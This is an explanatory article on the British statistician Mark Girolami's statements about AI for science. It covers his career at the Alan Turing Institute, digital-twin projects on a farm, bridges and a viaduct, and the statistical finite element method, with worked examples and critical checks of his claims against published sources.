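# Mark Girolami's public statements on the promise and limits of AI for science

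## Who Mark Girolami is and how he defines AI

Mark Girolami (born 1963) is a British statistician who holds a chair of civil engineering at the University of Cambridge. In October 2021 he became the first chief scientist of the Alan Turing Institute, the United Kingdom's national institute for data science and artificial intelligence (AI). In interviews, talks and an editorial, most of them from 2019 to 2023, he has discussed what people now call AI for science, which is the use of machine learning (algorithms that learn from examples) to make predictions, find patterns or propose hypotheses in research. He expects abundant measurements and machine learning to change science and engineering. He thinks engineers should combine physical models with data and state how uncertain the result is, and he warns that machine learning systems can fail in ways their makers do not understand.

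### From IBM to the Turing Institute

Girolami trained as a mechanical engineer and came to academia late, after working at IBM from 1985 to 1994 (as a chartered engineer, according to the University of Cambridge's *Professor Mark Girolami*). He then took a part-time PhD at the University of Paisley in statistical signal processing, the study of how to recover useful signals from noisy or mixed measurements. His 1997 thesis was on neural networks that separate mixed signals, such as one voice in recordings of several people talking at once. His first research was therefore in machine learning, when few people outside the field had heard of it.

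He described the effect of these years to Abigail Tomkins in *The data-centric engineering revolution*, an interview published around the turn of 2022. He said that his doctorate drew him to data and led him to work with every branch of engineering, and that his decade in industry "calibrated my expectations as to what scientists can actually achieve". This fits his tone in later interviews, where he is enthusiastic about technology but usually wants to know what it will do for a particular bridge or engine.

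He then held university posts at Glasgow and University College London, followed by the chair of statistics at Imperial College London. In March 2019 Cambridge elected him Sir Kirby Laing Professor of Civil Engineering, succeeding the engineer Robert Mair. Despite the title, he told Tomkins that he would not call himself a civil engineer and that he works as a statistician with civil, aeronautical, chemical, marine and agricultural engineers.

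Girolami was one of the Turing Institute's founding executive directors when it opened in 2015. From 2016 he led its programme in data-centric engineering, his name for engineering that puts measurement and data at the centre of design and operation. The Lloyd's Register Foundation, an engineering safety charity, provided most of the programme's funding. When the Institute created the post of chief scientist in 2021, it made the holder responsible for creating and delivering its scientific and innovation strategy and for its approach to ethics, according to the University of Cambridge's *Professor Mark Girolami selected as Chief Scientist of The Alan Turing Institute*.

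The Alan Turing Institute published its strategy, *Turing 2.0*, in March 2023, during his tenure. The strategy focused on challenges in three areas: health, defence and security, and the environment and sustainability. Its three goals were to apply world-class research to such challenges, train people in data skills and inform public debate. The chief executive and the chair of trustees signed the forewords, so the document is evidence of the policy Girolami was responsible for, not of his own words.

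### His present position

Girolami was still chief scientist on 16 June 2025, when he lectured in Cambridge on the Institute's work and its three challenges. By then Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, was pressing the Institute to concentrate on defence and had raised the threat of withdrawing its funding. In August the Institute agreed to "step up" its work on defence, national security and sovereign capabilities (Times Higher Education, *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure*, 2025). The chief executive, Jean Innes, resigned soon afterwards and planned to stay until the end of the year, according to UKTN's *CEO of Britain's national AI body resigns* (2025).

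Girolami then became acting chief executive, around the end of 2025 according to Innes's timetable. He was to resume his duties as chief scientist once a permanent head took over, according to Briefly's *Turing Institute Chief Scientist takes acting CEO role*, an undated digest of a report in The Register. His time as acting chief executive seems to have ended in the spring of 2026. On 11 May, HMGCC, the British government's centre for national security engineering, announced that its chief executive, George Williamson, had left to join the Institute, which fits a handover at about that time.

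Whether Girolami returned to his old post is less certain. For a session on 10 June 2026, London Tech Week's *Mark Girolami* lists him as "Executive Adviser to the CEO & Chief Scientist". This could mean that he was both an adviser to the CEO and the chief scientist, or that he advised both of them. The second reading is likelier, because the Institute had another chief scientist by then. SXSW London's *Jason McEwen*, a 2026 speaker page, describes McEwen as interim chief scientist and a professor at University College London who works on AI and astrophysics. London Tech Week's *Jason McEwen* has "Chief Scientist" in the heading and "Interim Chief Scientist" in the text. No start date for McEwen has come to light. The Alan Turing Institute also advertised for a permanent chief scientific officer, with a closing date of 2 August 2026, but no news of an appointment had appeared by early December.

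On this evidence, Girolami was chief scientist from October 2021 until about the end of 2025, then became acting chief executive, and has been an adviser since the spring of 2026. Undated profiles from The Alan Turing Institute and the University of Cambridge (*Mark Girolami*) still give his older title and are probably out of date.

Girolami is also no longer editor-in-chief of *Data-Centric Engineering*, the Cambridge University Press journal he opened with *Introducing Data-Centric Engineering* (Girolami, 2020). Its listed editors are now Alice Cicirello of Cambridge and Luca Magri of Imperial College. The date of the change is unknown.

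### The record of his statements

Girolami's general views are unevenly preserved, and the May 2020 editorial is the only text discussed here that he wrote himself and that survives in full. It also announces the launch of a journal, so it can be expected to promote the journal as much as argue a case. The Lloyd's Register Foundation, which paid for most of Girolami's programme, also supported the journal, and he discloses both the grant and his own positions.

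The next three sources are interviews. The Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a British professional body, published one in 2021 as Girolami became chief scientist. IET's *Sitting on data is like sitting on an oilfield* mixes quotation with paraphrase, so some of his views are in the interviewer's words. Tomkins published an edited question-and-answer exchange, which is closer to a transcript. The latest is a filmed conversation of 23 March 2023, *Thinking Machines and Data-Centric Engineering, with The Alan Turing Institute's Mark Girolami*, which Xandra (2023) published for an investment firm together with a written text.

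The Cambridge lecture of June 2025 is known from its abstract, in CSAR's *An Introduction to The Alan Turing Institute* (2025). The abstract lists achievements, such as a 3D-printed steel footbridge and a digital twin of British airspace (a digital twin is a computer model of a particular object or system, kept up to date with measurements from it), but gives no argument. Most of his quotable statements on AI therefore date from before the spring of 2023.

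### AI as data, computing and algorithms

In the IET interview, Girolami called AI "very much an umbrella term" for technologies based on data, computing and algorithms. He said plenty of people were crossing into philosophy and neuroscience with the aim of "solving intelligence", but his own approach rested on those three components.

Girolami defines AI by its ingredients. Alan Turing, whom he credits with the origin of the idea, asked whether machines could think, and most later definitions have also been based on what a machine can do. Girolami leaves that question aside, so his definition is very wide. It would include a program that fits a straight line through a table of temperatures, because the program uses data, computing and an algorithm, though few people would call it intelligent. He seems content with this breadth, since elsewhere in *Sitting on data is like sitting on an oilfield*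 he puts digital twins and the Internet of Things (everyday objects and buildings that send out sensor readings) in the same family as AI.

The wide definition is of practical use to an engineer because it makes AI continuous with statistics. The questions a statistician would ask about any estimate also apply to an AI system: where the data came from, how good the measurements were, and how large the error may be. But the definition offers no way to compare systems by ability. It doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a machine can plan an experiment, or how it differs from one that only recognises images, because it lists ingredients that both share.

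Girolami, who had worked on neural networks in the 1990s, used the same three components to explain why AI had become "big news" by 2021. He said that the algorithms of thirty years earlier had "plodded along", and that with far more data and computing power they could now recognise patterns and make decisions at almost superhuman levels. This explanation is only partly right, because it gives little credit to new algorithms such as the transformer, the network design behind today's large language models, which dates from 2017. The Institute's 2023 strategy gives a more balanced account that includes algorithmic innovation alongside computing power and better data.

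He was also impatient with predictions that robots would take people's jobs, which he traced to the 1920s and Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis*. He defined AI as a set of data-driven tools for solving real problems and opening new markets. He said this a year before the release of ChatGPT. By March 2023 The Alan Turing Institute considered the effect on employment uncertain but likely to be significant, with some jobs automated and many created. His definition gave little warning of such a change because it left out what machines can do.

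### "Engineering has always been data-centric"

Girolami also told Tomkins that "engineering has always been data-centric" and that if engineers can measure something, they will. In his account, they have always designed experiments, collected measurements, derived physical laws from them and used those laws in design.

In his editorial, Girolami supports the claim with two historical examples. He quotes the physicist Lord Kelvin, who said in an 1883 lecture that if you cannot express a thing in numbers, "your knowledge is of a meagre and unsatisfactory kind". He also cites the Guinness brewery, which was early to use data to control production. Its brewer William Gosset went to University College London in 1906 to study with the statistician Karl Pearson.

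Gosset's example is the stronger of the two. Kelvin was praising measurement in physical science, which tells us little about how engineers worked. Gosset had a production problem, because brewers could run only a few trials of each batch of barley or hops and the statistics of the day suited large samples. In 1908, under the pen name "Student", he published a way to work out how far off an average from a few readings may be. A company had a practical question, collected data on it and needed to know what conclusions the data could support, which is close to what Girolami means by data-centric engineering.

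As a later example, he told Tomkins that in the early 1960s Rolls-Royce began selling airlines "power by the hour" instead of engines, a business that depended on data about how the turbines were performing. This example concerns the running and upkeep of engines more than their design, but his definition covers both.

Girolami himself asks what the new name adds if all this is old, and whether the term will vanish as fast as other fashions in technology. His first answer, that the journal's referees and boards think otherwise, is weak because people who join a new journal have already accepted its premise. His better answer is that sensors and computing have changed what engineers can measure. Networks of sensors on bridges, viaducts and tunnels now deliver readings in volumes and at resolutions that nobody had before.

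A further difference, which he does not spell out, may be that sensor readings from a single bridge can be used to predict how that bridge will behave. In the older practice he describes, measurements informed general laws, which engineers then applied to any structure. Engineers with sensor data can make predictions from both the laws and the bridge's own readings, and they need to know how each method works.

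### Two ways to predict a bridge's sag

Suppose a steel footbridge 20 metres long rests freely on a support at each end. A crowd at the middle puts a load of 50 kilonewtons on it, about the weight of five tonnes. How far will the middle sag?

A mechanistic model is built from equations that state how a system works. For a simple beam, the theory of elasticity gives

sag = PL³ / (48EI)

where P is the load, L the length, E the stiffness of the steel and I a quantity that depends on the shape of the beam's cross-section. With E at 200 gigapascals and I at 0.002 metres to the fourth power, the sag comes to about 21 millimetres. Nobody has to load the bridge to find this out, and the bridge need not even exist yet, which is why designers rely on such models. But the equation holds only if the bridge behaves as assumed. If rust has locked the ends so that they cannot tilt, the 48 becomes 192 and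 the sag falls to about 5 millimetres.

A data-driven model learns its behaviour from examples. Engineers would record loads and sags for a year, fit a line or curve through the points and read off the sag at 50 kilonewtons. They wouldn't need a theory of steel, and locked ends wouldn't spoil the prediction, because the readings already include their effect. But the fit is reliable only near the recorded loads, and it can't be used for a bridge that has no sensors or hasn't been built. Large neural networks are also data-driven models, with millions or billions of adjustable numbers compared with two for a straight line.

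Uncertainty quantification means working out and stating how far a prediction may be wrong, usually as a probability distribution. Suppose the engineers' values for the load and the combined stiffness EI have independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 5%. The standard deviation of the error in the sag is then about √(5² + 5²), or 7%, which is 1.5 millimetres. Instead of reporting only 21 millimetres, they can report a 95% range of roughly 18 to 24 millimetres.

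The data-driven prediction can carry a range as well, and here Gosset's work comes in. Say that ten past readings at this load average 19 millimetres, with a standard deviation of 1.2. If the errors follow the usual bell curve, the 95% range for the next reading is

19 ± 2.26 × 1.2 × √(1 + 1/10)

or about 16 to 22 millimetres. With a very large number of readings the multiplier would be 1.96. The larger figure, 2.26, is Gosset's allowance for having only ten.

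The predictions of 21 and 19 millimetres differ, but their ranges overlap between 18 and 22, so the engineers have no reason yet to reject either model. They might well do better to combine the two, which is the aim of the statistical finite element method that Girolami and his colleagues developed. The first range, 18 to 24 millimetres, accounts for errors in load and stiffness but not for any fault in the equation itself. If the ends of the bridge had locked, the true sag would have been near 5 millimetres, far outside that range.

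## What he expects data and AI to do for science and engineering

Girolami's optimism starts with the range of data researchers can now gather. In the March 2023 interview, he told Xandra that it covers the details of the cell, "the darkness of the cosmos" and nearly everything in between.

### AlphaFold and the personal computer

His main example from science was AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. A protein's shape largely determines what it does in the body, and working it out in the laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold was trained on shapes that laboratories had already worked out. Girolami credited it to a combination of data, computing power and clever engineering. He expected such tools to help biologists trace the origins of disease, and he foresaw "a supercharging" of some kinds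 of scientific discovery.

AlphaFold is an unusually favourable case. Biologists had spent about fifty years depositing protein structures in a shared public archive, and they can check a prediction against a laboratory measurement. An engineer predicting how a particular bridge will age has no archive of thousands of identical bridges to learn from, only physical theory and measurements from that bridge.

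He compared the wider effects of AI to those of the personal computer, the internet and the iPhone, each of which gave many people a new capability that they used in ways nobody had planned. He thought AI would release creativity similarly, "in ways which we probably can't really know at the moment", and advised watching and waiting.

It is reasonable to expect surprising uses for a cheap, general tool. But the comparison doesn't show how large the benefits will be or when they will come, and Girolami chose three technologies that succeeded. Since he named no particular outcome, later events could hardly prove him wrong. He was more specific about digital twins. In *Digital Twins*, a Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering podcast recorded while he was chief scientist, he said they "may well be one of the biggest use cases" for AI, with major effects in medicine, agriculture, climate and structural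 engineering.

### How a digital twin works

A digital twin works in a loop. The underground farm in London that Girolami described to Xandra is a convenient example.

1. Sensors measure the object. In the farm they record temperature and humidity, among other things, and send the readings to a server in Cambridge.
2. The readings update the model. If the tunnel is warmer than the model predicted, the software adjusts the model until the two agree better.
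3. The model predicts what will happen next, or what would happen in a scenario, such as switching the lamps on two hours late.
4. Somebody acts on the result. A grower turns down a fan, for instance, though in other systems a controller does this automatically. The sensors pick up the effect, and the loop starts again.

An engineer who leaves out the second step has an ordinary simulation, which may gradually stop matching the real object. One who leaves out the third step is left with monitoring, which can be very useful but shows only what has already happened.

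### From the Antikythera mechanism to Apollo 13

Girolami presented this idea as having a long history in his Turing Talk, a lecture he delivered in London, Manchester and Belfast in February 2020. *Digital Twins*, an essay he published ahead of the tour, starts with the Antikythera mechanism, a device from about 100 BC that the ancient Greeks used to chart the sun and moon and predict eclipses. He calls it a mechanical twin. His example of an analogue twin is the tide-predicting machine that Lord Kelvin built in 1876. Tide predictions of this kind were later critical to the D-Day landings. His next example is Apollo 13, where engineers tested possible solutions on replicas on the ground after oxygen tanks exploded on the spacecraft in April 1970.

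Of the three examples, only Apollo 13 comes close to the loop described above, so the other two belong more to the history of prediction than to the history of twins. The Antikythera mechanism used fixed gears to predict movements in the sky, and nobody updated it with new observations. Kelvin's machine came closer, because its operators set it up with figures derived from past tides at a particular port. The Apollo engineers had to match their replicas to the condition of one damaged craft and send instructions back to its crew.

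In the essay, Girolami also imagines a "Digital Patient" on which doctors could try out treatments, cities that steer traffic away from schools and polluted streets, and a national twin on which ministers could test policies. He concedes that the full benefits are "still some way off", but says that Rolls-Royce already designs, tests and services engines using a twin. Engines are easier to model than patients or national economies, because engine makers can put sensors where they like and have better equations to work from.

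His own projects offer firmer evidence than these hopes. When judging them, it is important to distinguish monitoring that informed a decision from a digital twin that improved the outcome. To show that a twin improved the outcome, researchers need to know what would have happened without it. On a farm, for example, they could grow the same crop in two similar sets of racks and follow the twin's advice in only one.

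### The farm under Clapham

Girolami told Xandra that his team's digital twin had raised the farm's yield "by many percentage points". He mistakenly placed the farm in a disused tube line at Clapham Junction. According to the University of Cambridge's *Growing Underground*, it was in a Second World War air raid shelter 33 metres below Clapham High Street, more than a mile from Clapham Junction. The mistake is understandable, because the tunnels were meant to become part of the London Underground but never did (Ward, Choudhary and colleagues, 2020, *Continuous calibration of a digital twin*). Girolami seems to have given the right location in the podcast, judging by a summary from CSIC, the Cambridge Centre for Smart Infrastructure and Construction, where he was academic director.

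The farm grew salad leaves and herbs without soil, under LED lamps. *Digital twin of an urban-integrated hydroponic farm* (Jans-Singh, Leeming and colleagues, 2020), which Girolami co-wrote, describes 25 sensors that tracked 89 variables. Staff also recorded harvests and fan settings by hand. Jans-Singh and colleagues used a data-driven model to forecast the temperature. Ward and colleagues, again including Girolami, used a mechanistic model of heat and moisture in the tunnel. They ran it with many guesses for its unknown quantities, kept the guesses that best fitted the latest readings, and repeated this as new readings came in.

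The temperature forecasts were good, but the afternoon one was only slightly better than repeating the previous day's temperatures. Jans-Singh and colleagues tested them on 24 days in 2018. With the usual lighting schedule, the typical error over the next 24 hours was 1.0°C for the 4 am forecast and 1.3°C for the 4 pm forecast. The simpler method gave errors of about 1.4°C in both cases. The afternoon error fell to 1.0°C when the researchers supplied the hours the lamps had actually been on, which growers would have to know in advance. The twin advised the growers, who decided what to do, and did not control any equipment.

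The paper has some suggestive figures on yields. Jans-Singh and colleagues scored each crop's growth against its own average, set at 1. In 2017 salad rocket scored 0.93 at the front of the farm and 1.0 further in. The next year the growers planted more of it further in, and there it scored 1.4. The move can't explain most of that rise, because rocket in the same part of the farm had scored only 1.0 a year earlier, so something else must have changed. Red mustard also did better after a move to the warmer back of the farm, scoring 1.2, but its new racks had 40-watt lamps instead of 30-watt ones.

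The University of Cambridge reports that yields rose by 24% and growing times fell by 7% on average. "Many percentage points" is a fair description of 24%. However, the university doesn't give a starting date for the comparison or describe any racks run without the twin's advice. The farm was also new, and its growers were still learning how to run it. The twin may well have helped, but nobody can say how much of the 24% was due to it.

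On 28 April 2023, five weeks after the interview appeared, the farm's owner, Zero Carbon Farms, resolved to wind itself up, according to The Gazette's *Resolutions for Winding-up* (2023). Other indoor farms also failed as they struggled to make a profit against low-margin, heavily subsidised conventional farms (City AM's *Mahmud Kamani-backed vertical farm collapses after failing to find a buyer* lists several). The Clapham farm grew 12 times as much per square metre as a traditional greenhouse but used four times the energy. Higher yields evidently weren't enough to save the company, but its closure isn't evidence that the twin's recommendations were bad.

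### Two railway bridges in Staffordshire

Girolami's second example in the interview was a project on new railway bridges in Staffordshire. He said builders had embedded about 180 fibre-optic sensors in the concrete. Each sensor reflects light at a wavelength that shifts as the fibre stretches, which gives the strain, or stretch relative to length, at that point. Girolami said a bridge was now "monitored continuously" and "controlled continuously", and that its twin would reveal a developing fault long before the structure failed.

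Researchers fitted sensors to two bridges, one mainly steel and one concrete, and published sensor counts differ from Girolami's. Lau, Butler and colleagues, in *Real-time Statistical Modelling of Data Generated from Self-Sensing Bridges*, give 134 for the steel bridge alone, many of them on its girders. Butler, Elshafie and Middleton give more than 500 for the pair. Whether the monitoring was continuous matters more than the exact count. Febrianto, Butler and colleagues (2021) report in *Digital twinning of self-sensing structures using the statistical finite element method* that researchers monitored the steel bridge only "sporadically" for two years after its completion in 2016, and recorded about 130 trains. Huseynov (2023) reports in *Long-Term Performance Monitoring of a Staffordshire Bridges Using Digital Twin* that mains power arrived in January 2021. The team could not record around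 the clock until then, so Girolami's description fits the later system but not the bridge's first years.

Febrianto and colleagues, including Girolami, combined a mechanistic model of the steel bridge with its strain readings. The uncorrected model predicted strains that were too small. After the team corrected it with readings from 40 sensors on the east main beam, its predictions for that beam were close to the measurements, as one would expect. The west beam was a harder test because the team withheld all its readings. The corrected predictions there fell mostly between the original model's strains and the measured ones, so data from one side of the bridge removed part of the error on the other. Ten sensors on the east beam worked almost as well as 40, which suggests that such systems could be cheaper.

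The later monitoring produced a more immediately useful result. The Centre for Digital Built Britain (CDBB) at Cambridge reports that the team recorded 18,000 trains in a little over ten months. The heaviest load, a 750-metre freight train, used less than 15% of the structure's capacity. CDBB concludes that engineers could design future bridges with half the structural support and still have a safe margin. Huseynov was more cautious in February 2023 and listed lower safety factors as an open question. Girolami had been CDBB's academic director, and the centre had reason to present its project well, but a direct measurement of spare capacity is valuable however engineers use it.

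The word "controlled" has little support, since the system sends its results to a dashboard and Network Rail, which owns the bridges, decides what to do. According to Digital Twin Hub's *Digital Twin Journeys*, inspectors still go out to follow up what the sensors indicate. Girolami mentioned a fatal bridge collapse in Italy as the kind of disaster a twin could help prevent. That claim about early warning remains untested on the Staffordshire bridges, which are new and far stronger than their traffic requires, so there has been no serious fault to detect.

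### A printed bridge in Amsterdam

The Amsterdam footbridge was a stronger candidate for a twin because nobody had long experience with its material. Robots printed it from about 4.5 tonnes of stainless steel, and it opened over a canal on 15 July 2021. According to WorldAtlas' *World’s First 3D-Printed Steel Bridge In Amsterdam*, more than a hundred sensors supplied the twin with data on strain, displacement, vibration, temperature and air quality. In the podcast, Girolami called the bridge a "living laboratory" where engineers could take measurements and test new scenarios, such as heavier loads or hotter weather.

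Engineers at Imperial College London used physical tests and computer simulations to show that the bridge was safe to open, with no design rules for printed steel to rely on (Imperial College London's *World’s first 3D-printed steel footbridge unveiled by Queen Máxima in Amsterdam*). That assurance did not come from the twin, which the team was still developing in July 2021, according to the University of Cambridge.

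The city removed the bridge in October 2023, when its permit expired. This had always been planned, because the bridge was a temporary replacement for an older one under restoration. Parametric Architecture's *MX3D Bridge removed after permit expires and will be relocated* reports that it will move elsewhere for further research. No known publication compares the twin's forecasts with the bridge's later behaviour, and no decision is known to have been based on those forecasts.

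### A viaduct in Leeds

Girolami's fourth case is a damaged Victorian viaduct in Leeds. According to CSIC's summary of the podcast, he said Network Rail had identified it as possibly needing replacement. Sensor data then showed it was sound enough to stay in service, which avoided considerable cost, carbon emissions and disruption.

The viaduct, which the summary doesn't name, is probably Marsh Lane, a brick railway bridge from the 1860s that carries more than 200 trains a day. Network Rail repaired it in 2015 by filling small arches in its piers with concrete and adding steel ties. In *Structural Health Monitoring of a masonry viaduct with Fibre Bragg Grating sensors*, Alexakis, Franza and colleagues (2019) describe the 73 fibre-optic sensors that CSIC then installed under three of the arches. The researchers compared strains under trains of the same type running in the same direction, in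 July 2016 and three times from November 2017 to June 2018.

The strains had hardly changed at most points, but near the most damaged pier they had risen by 50% to 100%, and new fine cracks had formed in the bricks. The 2016 readings came from temporary sensors and the later ones from permanent sensors. The change of equipment might explain part of the rise, but the new cracks make a real change in the structure more likely.

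These findings are less reassuring than Girolami's account because they show local deterioration after the repair. However, a viaduct can deteriorate in places and still be safe to use, and Network Rail may have had other evidence. Girolami's statement, as CSIC relays it, is the only source found for the claim that monitoring kept the viaduct open.

If he is right, the Leeds viaduct is the clearest case of data informing an important decision, and it didn't require a full digital twin. Alexakis and colleagues compared readings statistically and had no model to predict the viaduct's future. They explain that old masonry is hard to model realistically because engineers seldom know its material properties or the loads it has carried.

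## How he combines physical models with data

In the earliest abstract found for his talks on this subject, the University of Cambridge's *The Statistical Finite Element Method* (2019), Girolami calls the finite element method (FEM), the standard way to solve the equations of physics for complicated shapes, "one of the great triumphs of applied mathematics". He then complains that engineers connect FEM to sensor data only by solving inverse problems, which means working back from measurements to unknown quantities in the equations. He thinks this places "unwarranted faith" in the equations themselves. He has since given other talks under much the same abstract, including one in October 2025, Politecnico di Milano's *Statistical Finite Element Methods* (2025).

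Girolami has warned about machine learning, but he also thinks engineers trust the equations in their physics-based models too much.

### Fitting a wrong model

For example, suppose the ends of the footbridge described earlier have locked, and the engineers measure a sag of 5 millimetres instead of the predicted 21. If they keep the free-end formula and raise the stiffness until the formula matches the measurement, their stiffness will be four times too high. The formula will then be right for any crowd at the middle of the bridge, but it will overestimate the sag by 25% for a crowd spread evenly along it, because locked ends also change the shape in which a beam bends.

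Model misspecification is a mismatch of this kind, which no choice of parameters and no amount of data can remove. According to *Considering discrepancy when calibrating a mechanistic electrophysiology model*, estimates from a wrong model usually still converge as data accumulate. With more data, the engineers would become more certain of a stiffness the bridge doesn't have.

Girolami traces his method to a project in Western Australia, where his team was helping Shell engineers predict solitons, large underwater waves that can damage ships and offshore structures. The engineers had computer models of their structures and data from many sensors, but no formal way to combine the two. He writes that engineering models tend to be idealised and that data can correct this, while a model can fill in where data is sparse. He and his colleagues, including Fehmi Cirak, a specialist in the finite element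 method, spent almost two years on a general method.

### How the finite element method works

Take a taut cable 4 metres long, fixed at both ends, with a tension of 20,000 newtons and a load of 100 newtons on every metre. Its true shape is a smooth curve. To find it approximately, an engineer divides the cable into short pieces, called elements, and treats each as straight. With four elements of 1 metre there are only three unknowns, the sags u₁, u₂ and u₃ at the joints. Each joint carries 100 newtons, and the forces on it must balance:

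20,000 × (2u₁ − u₂) = 100

20,000 × (2u₂ − u₁ − u₃) = 100

20,000 × (2u₃ − u₂) = 100

The solution is 7.5, 10 and 7.5 millimetres. In matrix notation, the three equations are A u = f, where A contains the stiffness of the system, u the unknown sags and f the loads. Models of real structures work the same way but can have several hundred thousand unknowns.

### Putting doubt into the equation

The ordinary finite element method gives a single answer. In *The statistical finite element method (statFEM) for coherent synthesis of observation data*, Girolami, Febrianto and colleagues (2019) replaced that answer with a probability distribution by treating the load as uncertain. This accounts for loads that nobody has measured. It can also account for physics missing from the equation, since a neglected effect often acts much like an extra force.

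They describe the uncertain load with a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over whole curves. At any chosen set of points, the heights of the curve follow a joint normal distribution. The user specifies an average curve f̄ and a rule for how strongly the errors at two points x and x′ vary together, such as

c(x, x′) = σ² exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

Here σ is the typical size of the error, and ℓ is the distance over which errors stay similar. Errors at points ℓ apart have a correlation of 0.61, and at points 3ℓ apart, 0.01.

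Dividing the object into elements turns this curve into a list of loads with average f̄ and a covariance matrix C, a table of how the errors vary together. Since u = A⁻¹f, the sags also follow a normal distribution:

u ~ N(A⁻¹f̄, A⁻¹CA⁻ᵀ)

The average, A⁻¹f̄, is the ordinary FEM answer. The second term is its uncertainty, which the engineer gets by passing the uncertainty in the load through the same physics. If the load on each joint of the cable has a standard deviation of 20 newtons, the sag in the middle has a standard deviation of 2 millimetres when the load errors rise and fall together (a large ℓ), but 1.2 millimetres when they are independent (a small ℓ), because independent errors partly cancel. This distribution is the prior, meaning what the engineer expects before seeing any sensor data.

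### Bringing in the sensors

Girolami and his colleagues link the prior to the sensor readings y by

y = ρPu + d + e

The matrix P picks out the model's predictions at the sensors, and the number ρ scales them up or down. The mismatch d is a second Gaussian process, with its own size σ_d and distance ℓ_d, that allows for errors scaling can't correct, and e is sensor noise.

The engineer seldom knows ρ, σ_d and ℓ_d in advance. For any values of these settings, the formulas give the probability of the readings that the sensors actually produced, averaged over all possible u. A computer samples many combinations, favouring those that make the readings more probable, and the engineer uses their averages. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, which is the distribution of u in the light of the readings. Writing ū and C_u for the prior's average and covariance, and C_d and C_e for the covariances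 of mismatch and noise, the posterior has

covariance: C_post = (ρ²Pᵀ(C_d + C_e)⁻¹P + C_u⁻¹)⁻¹

average: C_post (ρPᵀ(C_d + C_e)⁻¹y + C_u⁻¹ū)

With one sensor this is a weighted average. The model predicts a sag of 10 millimetres in the middle of the cable, with a standard deviation of 2. Say that a sensor there reads 12, with a standard deviation of 1, and set ρ = 1 and d = 0 for simplicity. Each number gets a weight of one over its squared standard deviation, so the sensor counts four times as much as the model:

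(10/2² + 12/1²) / (1/2² + 1/1²) = 11.6 millimetres

The new standard deviation is 1/√1.25, or about 0.89, which is smaller than either of the original two. An engineer who trusted the model completely would give its prediction a standard deviation of zero, and the answer would stay at 10 whatever the sensor read. An engineer who didn't trust the model at all would give its prediction an infinite standard deviation, and the answer would be 12.

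The reading also corrects the estimates at places that have no sensor. If the load errors rise and fall together, the estimates at the other two joints increase from 7.5 to 8.7 millimetres. Readings from one main beam of the Staffordshire bridge improved the predictions for the other beam in a similar way.

### Tests with a known answer

Girolami and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, so they knew the right answer. In one test the true curve had small ripples, while the model assumed a smooth load and predicted a height of about 0.25 in the middle, where the true average was 0.18. They simulated 4, 11 or 33 sensors, with 1 to 1,000 readings from each. Even a single set of readings improved the prediction considerably. With 11 sensors, the estimate of ρ went from 0.86 ± 0.12 after one reading per sensor to 0.770 ± 0.003 after 1,000, so the method scaled the model's predictions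 down by 23%.

A plate with a hole in it was a harder case. The team generated the true response with 53,248 elements and a different load, then tried to recover it with a model of only 208 elements. The corrected average again came close to the truth, but the estimated uncertainty was slightly too small near the centre of the plate and too large near its edge.

These tests favoured the method in one respect, because the simulated data fitted its assumption that the mismatch d varies independently from one reading to the next. Under that assumption, the mismatch averages out over repeated readings and the uncertainty about u shrinks towards zero. On a real bridge, much of the mismatch, such as the effect of a locked support, would be the same in every reading. More readings would not reduce that part, so the calculated range for u could be far too narrow.

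### Waves in a tank

The researchers in Perth then asked whether the method could be applied to solitons. Duffin, Cripps and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical finite elements for misspecified models*, a paper Girolami co-wrote, used the Korteweg–de Vries equation, a simple classical model of such waves:

u_t + αuu_x + βu_xxx + cu_x = 0

Here u is the displacement of the boundary between a lighter and a heavier layer of water. The subscripts mean rates of change over time (t) and distance (x). The term with c moves the wave along, the one with α steepens it and the one with β spreads it out.

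Because the waves move, Duffin and colleagues corrected the model step by step with a Kalman filter. At each step, the equation predicts the state a moment later, the filter corrects that prediction using the latest readings, and the next step starts from the corrected state. They added a Gaussian-process error inside the equation and re-estimated its size at every step. They did not use ρ or d.

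They first used data simulated from an equation with a term their model lacked. The model's uncorrected waves drifted out of place. With readings at 20 points, the corrected waves followed the true ones closely, although the method estimated the sensor noise at about 0.003 when it was 0.001.

The real data came from an earlier experiment in a tank 6 metres long, with fresh water lying on salt water. The experimenters tilted the tank by half a degree, returned it to level and recorded the waves with three gauges. Duffin and colleagues used the first 300 seconds of data. The model's waves were too fast and slightly too high before correction. Afterwards they matched the gauges closely and looked plausible along the whole tank. But the team had used all three gauges to make the correction, and had no measurements between them to check the rest of the wave. Withholding one gauge from the correction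 would have been a better test.

### How new is it?

In Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The Alan Turing Institute redesigns the finite element method (FEM)*, Girolami calls the approach "entirely novel". But *Stochastic forcing for better digital twins*, in the trade journal Oil IT Journal, suggested that there might be some "prior art".

The formula y = ρPu + d + e follows the statisticians Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan, who published it in 2001 as a way to calibrate computer models, and Girolami and his colleagues credit them. Data assimilation, which weather forecasters use to combine models with observations, is older still. In KAUST's *A Statistical Construction of the Finite Element Method* (2025), the abstract of a lecture in Saudi Arabia, Girolami criticizes data assimilation too for unwarranted faith in models. That criticism is too sweeping, because the Kalman filter has included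 a term for model error since 1960.

The new part of statFEM is that it derives the uncertainty in its prior directly from the physical equation, through A⁻¹CA⁻ᵀ, so the prior reflects the object's shape and supports. Kennedy and O'Hagan instead treat the computer model as a black box and fit a Gaussian process to the results of multiple runs. statFEM also estimates what the real structure is doing, whereas ordinary calibration looks for the best parameters. This is a valuable combination of older ideas, but it doesn't justify Girolami's statement that there had been "no real theory" of how to couple the physical and virtual worlds.

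*Theoretical Guarantees for the Statistical Finite Element Method* (2021) proves that as the elements get smaller, the method's results converge to the exact solution of the chosen statistical model, much as ordinary FEM results converge. The model itself may still describe the bridge poorly.

### Wrong parameters or wrong equations?

A sensor reading rarely shows which part of a model is wrong. If the cable sags by 12 millimetres instead of 10, the load may be 120 newtons per metre, or the tension may have dropped to about 16,700 newtons. Both give the same shape, so even with a sensor at every joint, the readings would be identical. The difference matters because an engineer would tighten a slack cable but not an overloaded one.

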